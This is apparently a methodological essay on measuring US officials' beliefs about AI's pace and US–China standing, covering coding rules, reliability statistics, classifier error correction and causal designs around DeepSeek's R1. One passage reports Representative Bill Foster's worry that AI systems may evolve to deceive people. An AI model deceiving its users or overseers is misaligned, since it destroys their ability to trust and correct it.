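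Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, contrasted the AI race with the moon landing, saying the finish line was "far less clear" for the United States and "may be achieving Artificial General Intelligence". He didn't say when anyone would cross it or who was closer, and he didn't quite state a leadership goal. Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, did state one in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He called it critical for the United States to be the "first mover" on AGI, but he gave no date either. Ricketts's sentence circulates as a stand-alone quotation, so a coder should find his full remarks before treating its label as final.

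These are the codes for ten of the statements:

| Statement | Rate, date or level of AI | Who is ahead | Earlier expectation | Whose view | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark: powerful AI buildable by late 2026 or early 2027 | Level and date | – | – | Own | Pace claim, timeline |
| Moran: AI will "soon" do its own research | Level, vague time | – | – | Own | Pace claim |
| Toner: company heads expect AGI in two to five years | Level and date | – | – | Reported | Pace claim, timeline |
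| Mace: some experts think AGI "just a few years away" | Level and date | – | – | Reported | Pace claim, timeline |
| Altman: "not a huge amount of time" ahead | – | United States | – | Own | Standing claim |
| Smith: "the fastest first mover" will win | – | – | – | Own | None |
| Cruz: China "aims to lead" by 2030 | Date only | – | – | China's goal | Leadership goal |
| Krishnamoorthi: China's "all-out push to dominate AGI" | Level only | – | – | China's goal | Leadership goal |
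| Ricketts: the finish line may be AGI | Level only | – | – | Own | None |
| Crawford: race "moving much faster than many think" | Rate, unclear of what | Unclear | That of "many" | Own | Mixed claim |

### Competition framing needs a separate label

Smith and Ricketts get no belief label, but both were plainly talking about a contest. Competition framing is a matter of emphasis, so coders should record it separately. Robert Entman's widely used account, *Framing* (1993), defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient. In doing so, a speaker promotes a particular definition of the problem, explanation of its causes, moral judgement or remedy, though a single passage need not include all four.

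Cruz's opening statement includes all four. The problem was that China might lead in AI. He blamed this danger on heavy European-style regulation, which he accused the Biden administration of copying. His moral judgement was that even friendly-sounding guidance was "a wolf in sheep's clothing". His remedy was light-touch regulation, including a bill for a "regulatory sandbox" to remove barriers to AI adoption. Another senator could have agreed with every factual claim Cruz made about China and still opened the hearing by talking about fraud or lost jobs.

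Entman's definition of framing depends on what a speaker makes prominent and what they leave out, so coders should judge framing on a whole speech or answer rather than a single sentence. They should also expect disagreement between speakers who share a frame. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, agreed at the same hearing that there was a race but said that "we need to understand what we're racing for". He disputed the idea that the race was purely commercial.

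### Do two coders agree?

Even with these rules, careful readers will disagree about some statements, such as Hinson's remark about copying. One coder might label it a standing claim, reasoning that a country replicating another's work must be behind. Another might reply that Hinson was complaining about theft and gave no ranking. To find out how often coders disagree, two people code the same statements independently and then compare results.

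Suppose that they read 200 sentences and decide whether each is a pace claim. The numbers are invented:

| | Coder B: pace claim | Coder B: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: pace claim** | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| **Coder A: not** | 15 | 140 | 155 |
| **Total** | 45 | 155 | 200 |

The two coders agree on 170 of the 200 sentences, or 85%, but mostly on sentences that are obviously not pace claims. At least one coder saw a pace claim in 60 sentences, and both saw one in only 30 of them.

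*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. Each coder used the label "pace claim" for 45 sentences, or 22.5%. If they had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "pace claim" for 0.225 × 0.225, or about 5%, of the sentences. Both would have chosen "not" for 0.775 × 0.775, or about 60%. Chance alone would therefore produce agreement on about 65%. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have achieved:

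kappa = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The correction matters more as a category becomes rarer. If each coder finds 10 timeline revisions among the 200 sentences, but they pick different ones, they still agree on the other 180. Their raw agreement is 90%, higher than before, even though they haven't agreed on a single revision. Chance agreement would be 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero.

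When a category is rare, a few sentences can change kappa a lot. Kappa would be about 0.79 if the two coders agreed on eight of their 10 revisions, and about 0.68 if they agreed on seven. A study of timeline revisions should therefore report the coefficient and also print the revisions, so that readers can check them.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

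For the pace claims, the coders disagreed on 15% of sentences. Krippendorff's method pools both coders' labels to calculate the disagreement expected by chance, here about 35%. Alpha is then 1 − 0.15/0.35, or about 0.57, almost identical to kappa.

Alpha is more useful for complicated coding because it works with three or more coders, allows for sentences that a coder skipped, and can treat some disagreements as worse than others. For example, if two coders record the date in a vague timeline as 2027 and 2028, alpha can count that as a smaller disagreement than 2027 and 2045. Because this codebook lets a statement have several labels, coders should calculate a separate alpha for each label. They may agree well on leadership goals, which usually contain a "must", and badly on mixed claims.

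Krippendorff usually requires an alpha of at least 0.8 and allows tentative conclusions down to 0.667. The invented coders fall short of both. They should go through their 30 disagreements, find the rule that caused them, and rewrite it. They should then test the new version on sentences neither has seen, because a retest on the old ones would mostly show that they remember the discussion.

A high alpha wouldn't prove that the labels are right. Two coders would agree about Cruz's sentence and both be wrong if they both mistook China's 2030 target for a forecast of AI capability.

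## What have counts and automated readings of these texts found?

Coding a hearing by hand is slow because the average transcript has about 1,800 sentences, so researchers have tried quicker ways to study what politicians and journalists say about AI. They have searched for keywords, grouped words into topics, picked out themes and had language models score what members of Congress say. They found plenty of talk about competition, and in Congress more of the talk about China comes from Republicans than from Democrats. They found very little about beliefs in fast or slow progress, mainly because hardly any of them made pace a category. No published study appears to code both pace claims and standing claims in US official texts from 2023 to 2025.

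### Keyword searches

The first counts covered news articles from before ChatGPT. For its 2020 study *Mainframes*, CSET searched more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and *Foreign Affairs* for an "AI competition" frame, meaning any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors. Most articles with the frame used it to explain the state of the world. Others used it to call for change, or criticised it.

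*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) extended the search to 7.9 million articles from 2012 to 2020. It counted the competition frame wherever AI appeared within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "rivalry" or "superiority". Of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, 3,207 used at least one of four frames. The competition frame occurred 1,702 times, compared with 688 for AI replacing workers, 670 for an economic gold rush and 480 for killer robots. As a share of articles on AI, the competition frame peaked in 2015 and later levelled out. Journalists were therefore describing AI as a race years before GPT-4 or R1 was released.

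None of the four frames was about the pace of AI. Imbrie and colleagues suggested a few more for future study, including "Speeding Bullet", but that frame is about AI speeding up warfare, not about AI improving quickly.

The search is also a poor guide to claims about US–China standing. John Moolenaar's statement that the United States leads in AI talent, research and infrastructure contains none of the paper's example search terms, so a search for those terms would miss it. The search would count a sentence that denies there is an AI arms race. It would also count mentions of races between companies, which may be why PR Newswire, a distributor of press releases, accounts for 380 of the 1,702 occurrences.

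To check for missed frames, Imbrie and colleagues read a sample of 250 articles and found "only six" that the search should have caught. That is about 2% of the sample, but the category is so rare that the same rate across more than 120,000 articles would mean about 3,000 missed articles, almost as many as the search found. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 1,000 to about 6,000.

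Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021), in *RheFrameDetect*, built a text classifier to detect such frames, hoping to track whether governments and companies were becoming more competitive. One of their examples is "5G race", which refers to a contest over mobile networks.

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) studied 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress between 2017 and 2019. He counted an innovation frame in 417 of them, an ethics frame in 413 and a competition frame in 187, or about one in eight tweets. He had no category for the pace of AI.

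Both studies also covered the *New York Times*, but their counts differ widely. Imbrie and colleagues found the competition frame there 105 times in nine years, while Schiff counted it in 3,957 of 5,773 articles from three years. They can't have been measuring the same thing, even though both called it competition. A claim that officials "mostly" talk about competition therefore means little without the rule used for counting.

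### Topic models

A topic model groups words that tend to occur in the same documents, without needing a list of search terms. It treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a mixture of words. The researcher then decides what each topic is about.

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, applied what it called an "AI topic analysis model" to 28 AI hearings from 2023. Its press release, *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), reports that Republicans were far more likely than Democrats to raise China and US competitiveness, while Democrats talked more about discrimination, misinformation and labour. The group also found that discussion in Congress moved over the year from deepfakes and proposals for a new federal agency to rules for particular sectors and harms. The release gives no figures for these differences.

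The party difference is one of subject matter. It is plausible, and NOTUS, a Washington news site, noticed the same Republican interest in China three years later. A topic model would probably group "China is catching up," "we must beat China" and "China will have AGI by 2028" together because they share much of their vocabulary, although the first is a claim about standing, the second a leadership goal and the third a timeline. It would scatter claims about pace among topics like biological weapons, jobs and elections, because their typical words, such as "soon" and "accelerating", turn up next to whatever the speaker is worried about. Kubli (2025), in *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing*, makes the general criticism that topic models often fail to distinguish an interpretation of an issue from a cluster of words that occur together.

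### Close reading of six hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, read all six hearings on AI oversight that Richard Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She analyzed them statement by statement, as in the codebook above, though most of her statements were about three lines long. She sorted the statements into three themes: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests ("AI nationalism").

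The last two themes, inevitability and nationalism, don't match beliefs about pace or standing. A person can think AI is inevitable and still expect it to take 50 years. Leach's inevitability theme does include a timeline, Blumenthal's belief that superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away". She groups it with remarks about genies and bottles because she was asking whether senators thought they could stop AI. Her nationalism theme includes a call by Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, to preserve the US lead, which implies that there is one. But it also includes a warning against copying Chinese regulation, which is not about who is ahead.

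Her reading did catch a dropped qualification that a word count would miss. Sam Altman told the senators that OpenAI's systems could not yet help to cure cancer or address climate change. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed such uses but left out the "not yet". If senators also drop qualifications when they repeat witnesses' forecasts, their timelines will sound more confident than the witnesses' own.

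Leach argues that the witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but her figures are inconsistent. She writes that 21 people testified and, a page or two later, that industry representatives made up ten of 16 participants. Her appendix lists 21 witnesses:

- Eight have the label "tech industry" alone, or 38%.
- Eleven have it alone or together with another label such as academia, or 52%.
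- Thirteen have it if former industry staff count too, or 62%.

The first five hearings had 17 witnesses, ten of whom are labeled as industry, either alone or with another label, so "ten of sixteen" may be left over from an earlier draft. Industry was certainly the largest group, but whether it was a majority depends on how one counts people like Yoshua Bengio, a university professor whom she labels as both academia and industry. She also places one of Dally's remarks in the first hearing, though he testified at the third. This error could matter to someone using her quotations to date a change of opinion.

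She looked for industry influence, did the coding alone, and chose representative examples without counting how often each theme appeared. Her work is good evidence that these ideas came up in the hearings, but it can't show whether any of them became more common between May 2023 and September 2024.

### Scores from a language model

An independent project has come closer than any of these studies to separating the two beliefs. An analyst had Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for statements on AI by every current member of Congress. GPT-4o then scored each member on three separate scales for how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about AI as a danger to humanity, and how far competition with China drove their position. The search found no substantial quotations for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. The analyst judged that roughly 20 members took AGI seriously, with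 no obvious difference between the parties.

The scales still don't measure pace or standing. A member can take AGI seriously without having any idea when it will arrive. On the China scale, 0 means that the member doesn't mention China or thinks it irrelevant, and 100 means that China is the only reason the member gives and that the race is a serious concern. The scale measures how strongly a member frames AI as a competition with China, so a senator could score 100 by saying either that the United States is far ahead and must stay there or that China has already won.

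The published list of members of Congress who take AGI seriously has 21 names. The analyst describes Rick Crawford, Brett Guthrie, Nancy Mace, Eric Burlison and Pete Ricketts as concerned only with losing the race to China, and Bruce Westerman and Elissa Slotkin as mostly concerned with it. Of these seven, all but Slotkin are Republicans. The analyst lists an eighth member, Nathaniel Moran, as worried about safety but still very focused on China.

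Twenty of the 21 entries include a quotation. Only two are clear enough to count as pace claims under the codebook in the previous section, and both come from Democratic representatives from California. Ted Lieu compares today's AI to a steam engine and expects it to become "a supersonic jet engine in a few years". Brad Sherman believes that a species more intelligent than humans will appear "in our lifetime". He doesn't mention AI in the quotation, so a coder should check his full remarks. Crawford's line about a race "moving much faster than many think" is the mixed claim discussed earlier. Blumenthal's remark that the future is "here and now" might be a pace claim, depending on what he was talking about.

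None of the 20 quotations clearly states where the United States stands relative to China. Mace comes closest when she describes what would happen "if we fall behind China", which only implies that the United States hasn't fallen behind yet. Burlison's and Slotkin's quotations don't mention a race or another country, although the analyst describes both members as preoccupied with China.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, reports a change of mind, which is rare in these texts. He says he has become "much more worried" over the past five years because AI systems may evolve to deceive, as living organisms have. He has revised a belief about danger, though a reader could easily mistake this for a revised timeline.

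GPT-4o had more material than the printed quotations, so this test doesn't show that the scores are wrong. Moran's entry, for example, quotes him on funding for oversight but omits his clearer statement that AI will soon be able to do its own research. The analyst checked many of the quotations against their sources and found very few fabrications and at least one small mistake. The scores also looked reasonable in spot checks, but the analyst warned that they were noisy and didn't publish an error rate. Each member has only one score on each scale, so the project can't show whether anyone's view changed after an event.

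MIT has similarly used a language model to rate AI governance documents by the risks they cover. These ratings could show whether officials' worries have changed, but not how soon they expect those worries to come true.

### Asking the members

In 2026, NOTUS classified 256 members of Congress as generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed. (Its party totals add up to 255.) Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. The reporter then emailed every member to ask whether the label was right, which none of the other projects did. Ten agreed to interviews, and 38 more sent statements.

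About a dozen Democrats moved out of the critical group after their staff objected. They made up about 9% of the Democrats in the sample, so roughly two-thirds of the sample's Democrats had counted as critical before the objections. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its boss was very positive, not mixed.

The objections are evidence of what members want on the record, which isn't always what they believe. Representative Dave Min, a California Democrat, had warned at a roundtable that people would feel the effects of AI "very soon" and that "a revolution" might follow. After the email, he sent a milder statement about exciting innovation and new challenges, and NOTUS moved him to the mixed group. Nothing suggests he had changed his mind about how soon the effects would come.

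A positive or critical attitude toward AI is neither a belief about its pace nor a belief about US–China standing. People can welcome AI because they think it will improve quickly, or because they think it will improve too slowly to be dangerous. But someone studying claims about pace could use the same method and ask Crawford's office whether he meant that AI was advancing quickly or that China was.

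### What the studies measured

| Study | Texts | Category closest to pace | Category closest to standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbrie and colleagues | News articles, 2012–2020 | None | AI as a race between countries or companies |
| Schiff | Tweets from Congress, 2017–2019 | None | Competition frame |
| Chamber of Progress | 28 hearings, 2023 | None reported | Concern about China and US competitiveness |
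| Leach | Six Senate hearings, 2023–2024 | AI is inevitable | AI nationalism |
| Language-model scores | Public statements of current members | Takes AGI seriously | China as a reason for the member's position |
| NOTUS | Statements and bills of 256 members | None | None |

Almost everything in the last column is competition framing, not a belief about who is ahead. These studies support the claim that officials often talk about AI as a contest, but they can't show that such talk took the place of revised timelines. Showing that would require coding the same dated texts, from before and after an event, for beliefs about both the pace of AI and US–China standing.

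### Collections of hearings

Two public collections offer a starting point for that work, but neither covers the period properly. Hiray, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CoCoHD*, gathered records of 32,697 hearings from January 1997 to January 2024, nearly all with transcripts. The collection extends about 14 months past ChatGPT's release, but its coverage of those months is thin because official transcripts can take years to appear. Hiray, Liu and colleagues could get only a limited number of 2023 transcripts for the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which they studied most closely.

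They also tested automatic labelling. They used keywords to find sentences about energy, then labelled 1,000 of them by hand for support of or opposition to fossil fuels. Of these, 291 turned out to be irrelevant. The classifiers they trained on these labels were better at finding relevant sentences than at telling support from opposition. Sentences about AI progress would probably also be easier to find than to sort into beliefs about pace and beliefs about standing.

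Hiray and colleagues then gave each hearing a single score by subtracting one kind of sentence from the other. This method would not suit pace and standing, because a hearing full of both claims and a hearing with neither would each score zero.

The second collection, from *C-QUERI* (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025), splits 16,130 hearings into more than three million utterances, each a run of consecutive words by one speaker. It ends in April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, but the paper measures several kinds of error that would also affect later hearings.

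Automated readings can attribute words to the wrong speaker. Rudra and colleagues checked 500 utterances from each Congress and found four errors for 2011–2012 but 77 for 2021–2022. In 69 of those 77, the software had run separate utterances together. Such an error could credit a witness's forecast to a senator. It could also make senators' beliefs seem to change between two Congresses when only the layout of the transcripts had changed.

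The software also had to distinguish questions from answers, and it was right about 87% of the time. It classified 291 of the 379 utterances in one group correctly and 88 incorrectly. The text describes the 379 as real questions, so the software would have missed almost a quarter of them. The caption to the results describes them as utterances the software had labelled as questions, so it would have wrongly included 88 answers. Anyone correcting a count of questions needs to know which description is right, because missed questions make the count too low and wrongly included answers make it too high.

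In a third test, Rudra and colleagues trained a classifier to guess a questioner's party from the question. It was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the larger party. When they left speakers' names in the text, accuracy rose to 92%, because the classifier could use the names instead of the wording. A classifier for standing claims might learn that Moolenaar often makes them and label his other sentences as standing claims too. Researchers should therefore remove the names of speakers and committees before training one.

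### How accurate are language models at this?

Rudra and colleagues also gave the party test to general-purpose language models without training them for it. On 10,000 pairs of questions and answers, the models did no better than always guessing the larger party. This is only a limited warning, because newer models may do better. A pace claim is also probably easier to recognise than a party, since the evidence for it should be in the sentence.

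Kubli is more optimistic, but his method still involves experts. A language model summarises each passage and proposes categories, the experts merge, discard or rename them, and the model then sorts the texts. His examples of proposed categories for European Parliament debates on AI are AI's benefits, its risks, and its effects on society and work. They don't include pace or standing, so a researcher who wants those categories should define them in advance. Kubli also notes that language models can fail in surprising ways on tasks unlike their training text. Separating "AI is moving fast" from "the race is moving fast" may be such a task, because the difference seldom matters in ordinary writing.

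No one seems to have published error rates for language models that label claims about the pace of AI and claims about US–China standing in these hearings. A researcher who wants to use such a model has to measure its errors on hand-coded sentences from the same texts.

### How errors can look like a change of belief

A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of real pace claims that it labels as pace claims. Its *specificity* is the share of other sentences that it does not label as pace claims.

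Suppose the hearings before some event contain 2,000 sentences, of which 100, or 5%, are pace claims. These numbers and all those that follow are invented. A classifier with 80% sensitivity finds 80 of the 100. If its specificity is 90%, it also wrongly labels 190 of the other 1,900 sentences as pace claims. It therefore labels 270 sentences, or 13.5%, as pace claims, and fewer than a third of those labels are correct.

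Now suppose that a Chinese company releases an impressive model. Officials make exactly as many pace claims as before, but they talk much more about races, speed and first movers. These sentences look like pace claims, so the classifier's specificity falls to 85%:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Real pace claims | 100 (5%) | 100 (5%) |
| Real pace claims that the classifier finds | 80 | 80 |
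| Other sentences that it labels by mistake | 190 | 285 |
| Pace claims reported | 270 (13.5%) | 365 (about 18%) |

A researcher looking only at the bottom row would conclude that officials had come to believe in faster progress. If the number of real claims about pace had doubled and the classifier's accuracy had stayed the same, the figure would have risen only to 17%.

Errors can also hide a real change. If the classifier labels sentences like Moran's as only about China, it will miss a larger share of the sentences about AI's pace whenever talk of competition increases. The count could then stay the same even as belief in fast progress grows. This fault would by itself produce the pattern of events often leading to talk of competition, so it is one possible explanation for that pattern.

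### Correcting the count

If the error rates are known, a simple formula gives the true share:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the Rogan–Gladen estimator to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For the hearings before the event, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, it gives (0.135 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.035 / 0.70, or 5%. For the hearings afterwards, with the same sensitivity but a specificity of 85%, it gives (0.1825 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.0325 / 0.65, which is also 5%.

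The formula works only with the right error rates. A researcher who measured specificity once, before the event, and used 90% for both periods would get almost 12% for the second, and would report that pace claims had more than doubled. Even a small error in the estimate matters. If the true specificity before the event is 90%, an estimate of 88% gives a corrected share of about 2% instead of 5%, and an estimate of 92% gives about 8%. Researchers comparing periods should therefore measure error rates in each one. They should also measure them for each kind of text, because a classifier that works on prepared statements may do badly on questions.

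*Design-based supervised learning*, which the political scientist Naoki Egami and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids the need to estimate those two rates. The classifier labels every sentence, and experts then code a random sample, in which each sentence had a known chance of selection. The errors in the sample show how far to adjust the total. In the simplest version, each sentence gets a corrected value:

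corrected value = classifier's label + (expert's label − classifier's label) / chance of selection

The labels are 1 for a pace claim and 0 for anything else. A sentence outside the sample keeps the classifier's label as its corrected value.

Suppose experts code a random sample of 400 of the 2,000 sentences from before the event, so each sentence has a one in five chance of selection. On average, they'll find 38 sentences that the classifier wrongly labelled as pace claims and four pace claims that it missed. Each error represents five in the full set, so the corrected total is 270 − (5 × 38) + (5 × 4) = 100. After the event, they'll find 57 wrongly labelled sentences instead of 38, and the corrected total is 365 − (5 × 57) + (5 × 4), which is also 100. This method doesn't require the classifier to be equally accurate in both periods.

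Estimates from real samples would vary around these averages. The standard error, which measures that variation, would be about 1.4 percentage points before the event, so the 5% estimate could easily be off by two or three points. Using only the 400 hand-coded sentences would give a standard error of about 1.0 point, so with a classifier this bad, the simple correction makes the estimate less precise. The full method uses the hand-coded sentences to learn how much weight to give the classifier's labels, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.9 points. That is a small improvement for labelling 2,000 sentences, so for a few hearings it may be better to hand-code more of them.

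Timeline revisions are harder still, because a random sample of 400 sentences might not contain any. Researchers can give sentences with dates or the term "AGI" a higher chance of selection, and the formula will adjust for this as long as they record each sentence's chance and leave none at zero. The correction can't make up for poor hand coding, though, because it only brings the count into line with the experts' labels.

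## What would show that an event changed what officials believe?

Showing that an event changed officials' beliefs requires evidence that their words changed, that the event caused the change, and that their beliefs changed too. Suppose a careful count finds that officials made more claims about US–China standing in the months after a model's release than in the months before it. The count shows that their words changed, but something else that happened in the same months may have caused the change. Even if the release was the cause, officials may have changed what they say without changing their minds.

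### Are the same people speaking?

A count can rise just because different people are talking. Suppose claims about US–China standing make up 70% of the AI statements in a China committee's hearings and 15% in a judiciary committee's, and all the hearings are equally long. These numbers are invented, as are those below unless a source is named.

| | Before the event | After the event |
|---|---|---|
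| Hearings held by the China committee | One in four | Three in four |
| Standing claims in the China committee | 70% | 70% |
| Standing claims in the judiciary committee | 15% | 15% |
| Standing claims in all hearings | 29% | 56% |

The overall share nearly doubles, though nobody has changed their mind or their wording. Congress had a shift of this kind in which committees held AI hearings. Richard Blumenthal's Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six in 2023 and 2024, while several of the prominent hearings of 2025 were in the House, including one in the select committee on China.

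Now suppose that the judiciary committee's share does change, from 15% to 25%, while the mix of hearings shifts as before. The overall share rises by 30 points, from 29% to 59%. The committee's change accounts for 7.5 of those points if one holds the old mix fixed, or 2.5 if one holds the new mix fixed. Most of the increase comes from the mix either way, but because the exact split depends on this choice, a researcher should report the figures for each committee as well as the total.

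Committees also gain and lose members, so following individuals is better still. *The political universe of Lyndon B. Johnson and his advisors* (2000) did this for one president, tracing changes in Johnson's public statements up to his decisions to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. Following an office is less reliable. *Introducing the United States Secretary of State (USSOS) Speech Dataset* (2026) covers speeches from 1997 to 2026, long enough for a good baseline. But Marco Rubio succeeded Antony Blinken in January 2025, so a difference between their speeches doesn't show that either man changed his beliefs.

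Following individuals is also difficult because many members of Congress say nothing about AI until an event prompts them to, so they have no earlier statement to compare. The event can also change what people are asked. A member who had thought for years that China was close behind might say so for the first time at a hearing about DeepSeek. The fairest comparison is between the same person's answers to similar questions, or between two of their opening statements, because answers are spontaneous and an aide may have written the opening statement. *Issues in assessing psychological characteristics at a distance* (2000), which introduces a set of papers on US presidents, lists the difference between prepared and spontaneous speech among the main problems of the field.

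### Did the event cause the change?

The simplest design compares statements from before an event with statements from after it. This requires a *baseline*, an estimate of what officials would have said if the event hadn't happened. The average of the earlier statements is often a poor baseline. Suppose that standing claims make up 10%, 14%, 18% and 22% of a committee's AI statements over four successive quarters. A Chinese company then releases a model, and the figure for the next quarter is 26%. That is 10 points above the earlier average, but the figure was already rising by 4 points a quarter and would have reached 26% if that trend had simply continued.

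The baseline also varies with the calendar. The intelligence agencies usually publish their threat assessment early in the year, and the US-China Commission reports in November, so talk of China rises around those dates regardless of what the laboratories are doing. A researcher can allow for this by comparing the same months in different years, and can also run the same before-and-after comparison on dates with no notable event. If a third of those dates show a jump as large as the one after the release, the jump is weak evidence that the release had any effect.

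A stronger design, called *difference-in-differences*, adds a group that was less exposed to the event:

effect = change in the more exposed group − change in the less exposed group

Suppose one committee gets a closed briefing on a new Chinese model and a similar committee doesn't. Claims about US–China standing rise from 20% to 35% in the first committee and from 18% to 28% in the second. The estimated effect of the briefing is 15 − 10, or 5 points, and the other 10 points come from whatever affected both committees. This assumes that the two would have changed by the same amount without the briefing, which is more plausible if their percentages had risen and fallen together for several quarters beforehand.

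The design suits a closed briefing much better than a famous event. When a model gets wide news coverage, every committee is exposed to it. The "less exposed" group then reacts too, so subtracting its change underestimates the effect.

All of these comparisons also rest on less evidence than the number of sentences suggests. Statements from one hearing resemble each other, because they share a topic, a chair and a set of witnesses. Statisticians adjust for this with a formula:

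effective number = total statements / (1 + (statements per hearing − 1) × similarity)

Similarity runs from 0, when statements from the same hearing are no more alike than any others, to 1, when they are identical. If the similarity is 0.2, 400 statements from eight hearings, 50 from each, carry only about as much information as 37 independent statements. One hearing before an event and one after it can't support much of a conclusion, however many statements they contain.

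Long time series help, but they don't settle what caused a change. Schiff used time-series models to test whether the public's tweets about AI predicted what members of Congress tweeted next. The public's attention to AI in general predicted Congress's attention, but its attention to AI ethics did not. He warns that these methods give only limited evidence of causation. The public and Congress might both be reacting to the same news, with the public posting first.

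### January 2025

The release of DeepSeek's R1 was sudden, widely noticed, and direct evidence about US–China standing, which makes it an appealing event to study. But its effects are unusually hard to separate from those of other events around the same time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3 |
| 3 January 2025 | A new Congress meets, and Republicans take control of the Senate |
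| 14 January | Biden signs Executive Order 14141 on AI infrastructure |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1; Trump takes office and revokes Biden's main AI order |
| 21 January | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate, a data-centre project, at the White House |
| 23 January | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 |
| 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall about 17% as investors react to DeepSeek |

These dates rule out some explanations. Trump's revocation of Biden's order wasn't a response to R1, since the Republican platform had promised it in July 2024. Order 14179, which called for American dominance in AI, can't have been a response to the market fall, because Trump signed it four days earlier.

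It is less certain whether Order 14179 was a response to R1 itself. The order doesn't mention DeepSeek, and it was signed three days after R1's release, which is very little time for the usual drafting and review. Presidents sometimes skip that process, so the timing makes a response unlikely but not impossible. A draft from before 20 January would show that the order wasn't a response to R1.

The dates of later texts rule out almost none of the possible causes. A sentence about China from March 2025 could reflect R1, the market fall, the new president or the new committee chairs. When the Senate majority changed, Ted Cruz became chair of the Commerce Committee and Blumenthal lost his subcommittee chair, so the speaker-mix problem arises here too. Schiff kept his study within one presidential administration, partly for methodological reasons, but any before-and-after comparison around R1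 has to span two.

Some narrower comparisons are still possible. John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi led the select committee on China both before and after that January, so a researcher can compare what each said about AI in 2024 and in 2025. A researcher can also compare officials by when they first commented on R1. Those who did so in the week between its release and the market fall were reacting to the model or to early reports about it, while those who first mentioned it on 27 January may have been reacting to the share prices.

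Checking what the same people said about other technologies would also help. If their talk of beating China rose just as much for shipbuilding and quantum computing, R1 probably wasn't the main cause. If it rose only for AI, R1 becomes a better explanation, though Stargate and the new administration's AI policy could also explain the rise.

### Do the words reflect belief?

An event can change what an official says without changing what the official believes. *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (2017), which introduces a collection of speeches to the United Nations, gives the example of President Barack Obama on Iran. In 2012 he told the General Assembly that a nuclear-armed Iran was "not a challenge that can be contained". A year later, after Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani president, Obama offered to give diplomacy another chance. The paper treats the change as a sign that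 such speeches are strategic. Obama could have given both speeches without changing his view of how close Iran was to a bomb.

Political scientists have tested how far public words match private ones. Many use *operational code analysis*, which turns a leader's speech into scores for broad beliefs about politics. The method sorts statements into hostile ones, such as threats, and cooperative ones, such as promises, according to War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy. In the usual computer version, one score is based on the actions the leader attributes to others, and equals the cooperative share minus the hostile share. If 60% of those actions are cooperative and 40% hostile, the score is 0.2. Researchers who use the method assume, as Dyson (2017) puts it in a profile of Vladimir Putin, that a political actor's beliefs "are present in their public speech".

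In 2009, Jonathan Renshon tested whether a leader's public statements match his private ones by studying John F. Kennedy, one of the few presidents who recorded his private meetings. He scored Kennedy's public statements and transcripts of his private talk in the same way, and the results broadly matched. This supports using public speech as a guide to a leader's general outlook.

A similar comparison for Saddam Hussein, who also taped his meetings, used 330,000 words of public speech and 58,000 words of private speech. It scored four traits in his speech overall and when he spoke about the United States, Iran and Israel, giving 16 pairs of public and private scores. In 13 pairs, both scores fell on the same side of the average for world leaders. The clearest difference was that Saddam spoke in more definite terms in public. He also described the United States as more hostile in public. If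 American officials do the same, they will sound more certain about timelines in public than they are, and will describe China in more alarming terms than they do in private.

These results give only limited support for inferring officials' beliefs about AI from hearings. A hostility score describes an outlook that may last for decades, but a belief about when AGI will arrive is a specific estimate that could change in a week. A leader could also be sincere about who the enemy is and still slant a forecast to win a vote.

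A leader's public and private views can also match overall but differ during a crisis. Another study of Kennedy found evidence that he was belligerent in private at the start of the Cuban missile crisis. Researchers should therefore be more cautious when studying the days after a shock than when studying a whole presidency.

Private records aren't a perfect standard either. University of Virginia Press' *Preface, The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy* describes a recorder on Kennedy's office telephone that he could switch on himself. So he had some choice over which conversations were recorded, and he knew he was being recorded when most of the people he spoke to did not.

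Social pressure is also a reason to doubt that official texts reflect what officials believe. *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, Bocconi University's summary of Luca Braghieri's research on college students, reports that concern about how others see them makes people's public statements up to 50% less informative about their private views. Senators are in a very different position from students answering questions on sensitive subjects. But a senator who privately expects superintelligence within five years may also worry about sounding foolish, while few senators would be embarrassed to say that America must beat China. If so, official texts would contain fewer claims about the pace of AI than officials' beliefs would justify.

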